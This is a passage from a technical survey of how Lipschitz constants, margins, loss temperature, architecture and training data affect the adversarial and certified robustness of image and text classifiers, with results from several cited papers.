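The same experiment shows that a stable embedding does not guarantee high accuracy. Under the stronger attack, the average cosine between clean and attacked embeddings was 0.626 for TeCoA, which uses class names to fine-tune CLIP against attacks, and 0.600 for the smoothed original CLIP. Yet accuracy was 29.0% with TeCoA and 87.2% with smoothed CLIP. Xia and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the embeddings during adversarial training. The embeddings of different images may also have moved closer together, so that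 a smaller movement leads to a wrong answer, but the experiment did not measure this.

An upper bound on stretch cannot prevent such a collapse, so matching also needs a lower bound:

K_L · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − y‖.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition to study defences that look for similar queries. An attacker without access to the weights has to send many nearly identical images. The defence stores recent queries and flags a new one if its embedding is within a threshold distance τ of a stored query's embedding.

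With K_L = 0.5, K_U = 2 and τ = 1, the defence flags every pair of images less than 0.5 apart and no pair more than 2 apart. Between these distances, whether it flags a pair depends on the direction in which the images differ. If an attacker's queries are at most 0.6 apart and unrelated images are at least 5 apart, some threshold catches every attack query without a false alarm whenever K_U/K_L is below about 8. The guarantee is therefore strongest when this ratio is close to 1.

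Hooda and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise δ to an image, the detection rate is at most the probability that

‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − q),

where M is the average distance between natural images and q is the false-alarm rate. Lowering q lowers this ceiling, which is the trade-off in the title. A larger ratio raises the ceiling, and Hooda and colleagues infer that a larger ratio allows better detection. However, a higher ceiling does not guarantee a higher detection rate.

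The ceiling on the detection rate is also too high to matter in typical cases. On a 32 × 32 colour image, noise of standard deviation 0.01 has a length of about 0.55, while two images that typically differ by 0.1 per value are about 5.5 apart. With these values, the theorem allows a detection rate of practically 100% at any ratio and any false-alarm rate.

In the experiments with two existing defences, Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms. Noisier queries were harder to catch, but they also gave the attacker a worse estimate of how to change the image. PIHA's stretch varied more than Blacklight's across 10,000 sampled pairs, and PIHA detected more attacks. That agrees with the inference about the ratio, but it is only one comparison, and the theorem requires a continuous extractor, which neither defence uses.

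No continuous extractor with fewer outputs than inputs can have a positive lower bound K_L over the whole pixel space, because some small changes to the input leave its embedding unchanged to first order. A positive bound can hold only on a smaller set, such as natural images, but that may be enough to keep the embeddings of gallery images apart.

### Text

A Lipschitz constant compares distances, and there is no natural distance between sentences. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that changing "I am happy" to "I am sad" reverses the sentiment but leaves the sentence structure the same, so whether the edit counts as small depends on the task. Gaussian noise doesn't help either, because we cannot add a small random number to a word.

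Sun and colleagues measure distances inside the network instead. For two examples from the data, they divide the difference in loss by the distance between the hidden representations at a chosen layer. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.4 when the representations are 2 apart and 8 when they are 0.1 apart. They call a model knowledge continuous if the average of this ratio over the data is below a chosen limit. They prove that a low average makes a large change in loss unlikely when the representation moves only a short distance. The definition applies to any type of input and to transformers.

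This guarantee is much weaker than a Lipschitz bound because it is an average over typical data, while an attacker looks for atypical inputs. A model with zero loss on every example in the data has an average of zero, even if adversarial examples lie very close to those examples. The definition also needs a loss, and therefore a task, so it doesn't certify a text embedding for uses that nobody has specified yet.

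The guarantee also applies only to movements of the hidden representation, not to edits to the text. To apply it to an edit, we would have to know how far replacing a word can move the representation. For images, a Lipschitz bound on the extractor limits how far a change to the input can move it. A sentence has finitely many one-word replacements, so a developer could measure the effect of each one directly, but the number of combinations grows quickly when an attacker can replace several words.

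## Is a small Lipschitz constant sufficient for robustness, and is it necessary?

A small Lipschitz constant is not sufficient for robustness by itself, because it protects a prediction only if the margin is large by comparison. If the classes lie far enough apart, there is a function that combines a small constant, large margins and high accuracy, but nobody has yet trained one, even for images as simple as those in CIFAR-10. A small constant is not strictly necessary either, because a network can be steep in places that no small change to real data can reach.

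### If classes are far apart, a robust classifier exists

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every input and robust within a radius of r.

Let dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of class i. The extractor computes one coordinate per class, dᵢ(x)/r, and the head picks the class with the smallest coordinate.

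1. If x moves by a distance t, the triangle inequality limits the change in each dᵢ to t. Each coordinate therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
2. At an input of class y, coordinate y is 0 and every other coordinate is at least 2.
3. If an attacker moves x by less than r, each coordinate changes by less than 1. Coordinate y stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the label stays the same.

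The theorem states the Lipschitz constant 1/r for a neighbourhood of each input, but the triangle inequality holds for all pairs of inputs, so the same constant holds globally. This classifier is therefore not steep anywhere, even between the classes.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already built a similar function from a finite set of labelled examples. They report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A Lipschitz classifier could therefore be provably robust for those images within an ℓ2 radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the common test radius of 36/255. It would also withstand every ℓ∞ change of 8/255, which has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. Huster and colleagues add that their function would probably do badly on new images.

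### How far apart real images are

Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. They treated a few images in SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes) as exceptions because they were extremely noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels.

| Data set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack size |
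|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The theorem guarantees robustness up to half the smallest distance. For CIFAR-10 this radius is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size, and for SVHN it is 0.047, about one and a half times. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, but these figures suggest that such pairs are too rare to explain the low robust accuracy of trained networks.

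Yang and colleagues use these distances to answer an earlier argument, by Tsipras and others, that accuracy and robustness must conflict. In the example Tsipras and others give, one input coordinate gives the label but is occasionally wrong. The other coordinates are noisy numbers that average r for one class and −r for the other. The conflict arises only for attacks of size 2r or more, which are large enough to swap the two averages. The classes in this example overlap because the noise has no upper limit, whereas the classes in the image data sets are separated.

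Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, object that separation does not ensure that a new image lies closest to its own class. They gave each test image the label of its nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance. The label was wrong for 82% of the test images on CIFAR-10, 79% on Restricted ImageNet and 21% on MNIST. (They call these figures accuracies in their table but treat them as error rates in the text, which is the only plausible reading.) If we built the classifier in the proof from the training images alone, its labels on new images would be stable, but on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet most of them would be wrong.

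The failure of one simple classifier does not rule out a better one, so Park and colleagues go too far in concluding that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in pixel space. Their objection does show that the existence proof gives no method for learning a robust classifier from a limited number of images.

### Measured constants and accuracy under attack

Yang and colleagues also estimated local constants for trained networks. They searched near each test image for the largest change in the network's outputs per unit of ℓ∞ change in the input, then averaged these values over the images. The search may miss the steepest direction, so the true averages could be higher. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD with changes of up to 0.031. A weight in TRADES sets how strongly it smooths the network.

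| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Locally linear loss | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

Overall, the networks with smaller constants are more robust. But the weaker version of TRADES gives almost the same constant as the gradient penalty and twice the accuracy under attack. The network with a locally linear loss is slightly more robust than the one with the gradient penalty, even though its constant is three times as large. Differences in the margins probably explain this, but the researchers did not report them.

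Too much smoothing can also reduce accuracy under attack. For the smaller of two MNIST networks, the strongest TRADES setting gave a Lipschitz constant of 2.9 and an accuracy under attack of 93.7%. Adversarial training gave a larger constant, 8.8, but a higher accuracy under attack, 97.2%. The smoother network lost almost two points of accuracy on clean images, and those errors also count against its accuracy under attack.

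### A bound that cannot recognise a simple function

According to Huster and colleagues, the main obstacle is not the Lipschitz constant itself but the usual way of bounding it. Their example is the absolute value |x|, whose slope is never larger than 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| by mapping x to the pair (x, −x), applying ReLU to each entry, and adding the results. In ℓ∞, the first layer has a norm of 1 and the second a norm of 2, so the product rule gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, although the function's true constant is 1.

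No other choice of weights avoids this. Huster and colleagues define the intrinsic variability of a piecewise linear function's slope as the sum of the sizes of all its changes in slope, plus the sizes of its slopes at the far left and far right. This total is 2 for a straight line of slope 1 and 4 for |x|, whose slope changes by 2 and has a size of 1 at each end.

As the input to a ReLU network moves along a line, a unit's total is the sum of the absolute changes in its slope, plus the absolute values of its first and last slopes. A linear layer multiplies the largest total among its inputs by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm, and a ReLU never increases a total. If the input moves at unit speed in the ℓ∞ norm, each input coordinate has a total of at most 2, so a network whose layer norms multiply to k has a total of at most 2k. The function |x| has a total of 4, so a network that computes it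 must have k of at least 2, even though the function's Lipschitz constant is 1.

The gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant grows with the number of corners. A zigzag with nine corners, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, has a total of 20, so its product bound is at least 10, although its true constant is 1. A certificate based on the bound would give at most a tenth of the radius that the true constant allows.

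The paper extends its result to ℓ2 using an inequality between matrix norms that does not hold in general. However, we can check the ℓ2 case directly for |x| and a network with one hidden layer. The slope must change from −1 to 1, so the absolute values of the products of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights must sum to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two spectral norms is then at least 2.

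Huster and colleagues saw signs of this limit when they penalised the product bound while training MNIST networks with 500 hidden units. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified region at first, then stopped helping, even on the training images, so they concluded that the networks were underfitting.

Treating two layers together gives a tighter bound, which is the largest norm resulting from any combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For |x| this gives the correct value of 1. But no input can produce some of these combinations, so this bound also becomes very loose for functions with many bends.

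### How newer activations remove the limit

A network using GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values, can represent |x| with a tight Lipschitz bound. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2. Sorting puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The second layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which returns |x|. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1.

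*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This is close to the "universal Lipschitz networks" that Huster and colleagues had called for. However, the theorem assumes a limit on the sum of absolute weights in each row, so it does not directly cover most practical networks, which use orthogonal matrices.

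### A constant of 1 does not restrict the decision boundary

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant restricts which functions it can represent. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) gives the example of 1/x between 0.5 and 1. Its slope reaches −4 at x = 0.5, so no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 fits it well. But a classifier doesn't have to match particular values. With two classes, its score only has to be positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other.

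Béthune and colleagues therefore use the signed distance function. Its value at x is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive for one class and negative for the other. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however jagged the boundary is, and the certificate it gives at each input is exactly the distance to the boundary. If the classes are separated, a network with a constant of 1 can classify every input correctly.

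One Lipschitz-constrained network was trained to reproduce the signed distance to a nearly fractal snowflake curve. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. The second result shows that the decision boundary can be very complex, but not that it is robust, because a network can fit random labels even when the boundary passes very close to the training images.

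A small Lipschitz constant is necessary only in the sense that every robust two-class classifier has an equivalent with a small constant. If a classifier's label is stable within r of every data point, the signed distance to its decision boundary gives the same labels, has a constant of 1 and is at least r in size at every data point, so it certifies robustness out to r. The original network may still have a huge constant, and computing its equivalent may be impractical.

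### The loss sets the balance between accuracy and robustness

If a constant of 1 allows any boundary, the lower accuracy of these networks needs another explanation. Béthune and colleagues point to the training loss, particularly its temperature τ, which multiplies the score before the loss turns it into a probability. Rescaling a classifier's scores after training cannot change its certified radius, but training with a different temperature changes the boundary the network learns.

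If two images each lie 0.1 from the boundary, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side, then with a Lipschitz constant of 1 their scores can be at most 0.1 in absolute value.

| Temperature | Pull on the correctly classified image | Pull on the misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 100 |

The pull is how much the loss falls per unit of improvement in the score. At a temperature of 1, the two images count almost equally, so training mostly raises the average margin, even if some errors remain. At a temperature of 100, training concentrates on the misclassified image, which improves accuracy but does little to widen margins that are already positive.

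In the limit of very low temperatures, training maximises the average signed margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can misclassify close to 50% of examples even when the two classes do not overlap. In a toy problem where each class had a large cluster and a small one, a low temperature made the network ignore the small clusters as if they were noise.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with a well-chosen loss. Changing the loss's temperature or target margin moved similar networks along a curve from high accuracy to high robustness. The constraint therefore accounts for less of the accuracy gap than many researchers had assumed, but tuning the loss does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

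Unless training limits the Lipschitz constant, cross-entropy keeps increasing it even after accuracy stops improving. The loss on correctly classified data can approach zero only if the constant grows without limit. In one MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A large constant may therefore reflect long training rather than a difficult task.

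### Why large layer norms can accompany robustness

Liang and Huang question whether penalising layer norms helps at all, because large norms may not lead to a large global Lipschitz constant, and a large global constant may not lead to a large local constant near the data. The usual argument for the penalty assumes both steps, and adds that a large local constant lets a small attack change the label.

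A network's layers can have large weight norms even when its global Lipschitz constant is zero. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by 1,000 and applies a ReLU, and the second multiplies by −1,000 and applies another ReLU. The output is always zero because the input to the second ReLU is never positive, yet the product of the layer norms gives an upper bound of one million on the Lipschitz constant.

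The global constant can also be large while the local constant near the data is small. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the simplest case, a classifier that separates two points by switching its output abruptly halfway between them. The abrupt switch means the classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet each point keeps its label under any change shorter than half the distance between them. Liang and Huang similarly prove that if the classes are separated, there is a perfectly robust neural network with a Lipschitz constant as large as we like.

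For the same reason, penalising the norms can increase the true Lipschitz constant. In the earlier two-layer example, where the layers stretched different coordinates, the bound was 6 and the true constant was 3. If both layers instead double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, the true constant rises to 4 but the bound falls to 4, so a penalty on the product of the norms is lower for the second network.

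Liang and Huang trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several norm penalties. None of the networks withstood ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, so the researchers compared them under AutoAttack at 1/255. The table shows some of the ResNet-18 results. Norm decay penalises the ℓ∞ norm of each layer, and clipping limits each layer's singular values.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
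|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.2% | 37.0% |
| Weight decay, weakest | 92.7% | 40.9% |
| Weight decay, strongest | 94.3% | 28.2% |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 94.2% | 43.2% |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 93.6% | 35.2% |
| Norm decay, strongest | 93.0% | 20.0% |

Mild limits sometimes helped, but strong ones usually reduced robustness. Adversarially trained networks had layer norms about as large as those of ordinary networks, or larger, despite being far more robust.

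This is good evidence against using layer norms to measure robustness, but weaker evidence against Lipschitz methods in general. ResNet-18 normally includes batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output, so smaller weights in a layer need not reduce the slope of the whole network. Unlike methods built around a known Lipschitz constant, the penalties also produced no useful certificate and did not train for larger margins.

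### Width, depth and the constant

Larger networks tend to have larger upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calculates a bound for networks with random Gaussian weights. A layer with h inputs and h outputs contributes a factor of 2√h times the standard deviation of the weights. If that standard deviation stays fixed, making every layer four times as wide doubles each factor, which multiplies the bound for ten layers by 1,024. But common initialization methods use smaller weights in wider layers, which largely cancels the effect of width.

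Huang and colleagues adversarially trained 125 versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, each with a different number of blocks in its three stages, to see how size affects robustness. The best version, with 22 million parameters, kept 54.0% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD at 8/255. The standard version, with 46 million, kept 51.4% and ranked 45th. The five best networks all had few blocks in the last stage. Narrowing only the last stage also raised accuracy under attack, from 52.0% to 54.3%.

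Greater robustness did not always come from a smaller constant. Narrowing the first stage lowered that stage's measured constant but not the whole network's, because later layers changed as well. Narrowing the second stage lowered the whole network's constant, but robustness did not improve. Shrinking the best design to a quarter of its width reduced its constant sharply, but also lowered its clean accuracy from 87.0% to 80.6% and its accuracy under attack from 55.0% to 50.9%.

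These estimates come from attacks on test images, so they are much closer than the product bound to how much the network stretches distances near those images. But they cannot predict robustness without the margin, and a network that is too small may not learn large margins.

### Can a network be robust if its embeddings move without limit?

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an extractor with no useful Lipschitz bound. A tiny change to the input can move the embedding any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random low-dimensional subspace that the attacker cannot choose. If the attacker could move the embedding any distance in any direction, no classifier head could stop them from changing the label.

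Even if an attacker can only move in random directions, a head that must always give a label still fails for at least one class. The proof uses a ball in embedding space so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre. However the boundary is bent, some class occupies at most half of the ball, so a random point in the ball has at least about a 50% chance of carrying a different label. An attacker who starts from an embedding of that class and moves far enough in a random direction therefore reaches a wrong label about half the time.

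The result changes if the head can abstain. Balcan and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour head that gives a label only if a training embedding lies within a distance τ, and otherwise returns "don't know". Most of the embedding space is farther than τ from any training embedding, so an embedding that moves far along a random line usually gets "don't know". It can get a wrong label only if the line passes within τ of a training embedding from another class.

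In high dimensions, a random line is extremely unlikely to pass close to a wrong-class embedding. If the embedding is a distance D away, the chance that the line passes within τ of it is at most (τ/D)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of embedding coordinates. With 64 coordinates and τ equal to half of D, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁹, and the chance of passing that close to any of 50,000 such training embeddings is still below 10⁻¹⁴. The protection weakens as the attacker's subspace gains dimensions, because the exponent becomes n minus the dimension of the subspace.

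A small τ makes wrong labels rarer but also makes the head abstain more often on clean inputs. The method therefore needs embeddings that cluster tightly within each class and lie far from other classes. An attacker can also still force a "don't know", which may be harmful in itself, for example if a system has to decide quickly.

The assumption about directions is the weakest part of the model. An image has thousands of pixel values and an embedding may have only 64 coordinates, so small changes to the image can usually move the embedding at least a little in every direction. An attacker with access to the weights can then choose the most harmful direction. The slides for a later talk, *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2024), relax the assumption slightly by letting the attacker choose how the random directions are distributed, as long as the distribution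 is smooth. The theory therefore proves that robustness against some attackers does not require a Lipschitz extractor, but it does not show that ordinary networks can do without one.

### Why certified accuracy is still low

CIFAR-10 classes are well separated, and networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent any boundary between them. People classify these images accurately and are not misled by faint changes. Yet the best certified networks fail on almost a fifth of the test images at a radius of 36/255. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main limit on robustness is the amount of training data.

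They prove that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one. In their example, every input coordinate except the last is either 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of these coordinates. The last coordinate is tiny, but its sign always gives the label.

An accurate classifier needs only the last coordinate. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function of the others. The label for one combination reveals nothing about the label for another, so the learner has to see almost every combination. With 23 coordinates, the other 22 have about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible functions, robust accuracy is then at most 50.6%, barely better than guessing, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

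Prach and Lampert also prove that enough data always solves the problem if a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded. But the number of examples they prove sufficient grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, their formula gives 37 × 10³⁰⁷² examples at an ℓ∞ margin of 0.1. The data requirement in Béthune and colleagues' guarantee that classifiers with a margin will generalise also grows exponentially with dimension. Both results cover worst cases, and real images have far more structure, so the formulas don't show how much data CIFAR-10 needs.

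To test whether real images resemble the example, Prach and Lampert ranked directions in CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them, then trained networks on only some of the directions.

| Directions kept | Share of variation | Test accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Directions with hardly any variation are enough to classify most images, but an attacker can erase these small signals. Signals in the directions with the most variation are harder to erase but much less useful for classifying new images. When the researchers kept only the 16 directions with the most variation and all those after the 512th, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but robust accuracy was only 35%. CIFAR-10 therefore has a milder version of the problem in the proof. Most of the information that a robust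 classifier can use seems to lie in the directions between these two groups.

Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points, with total computation held fixed. Training for longer on the same data helped less. The gains that Hu and colleagues obtained from synthetic images fit this pattern. The gain per doubling must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, as it already did on MNIST.

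The gap on CIFAR-10 is a problem of generalisation, not capacity. Prach and Lampert trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Huster and colleagues had earlier found weak certificates on training images, but newer layers and activations seem to have largely solved that problem. The architecture does not prevent generalisation, since Prach and Lampert could train the same design to 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss, but not to both at once.

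Adversarial training has a similar problem. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, it reached about 93% accuracy on attacked training images but only 43.5% on attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the stronger version of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% accuracy under attack and lowered its local Lipschitz constant from 13 to 8. With adversarial training, dropout slightly lowered accuracy under attack and raised the constant. Better regularisation can therefore close part of the gap, but the benefit depends on the training method.

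Capacity may matter more on larger data sets. Hu and colleagues' networks clearly improved with extra width on ImageNet, and Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help when there is much more data to fit.
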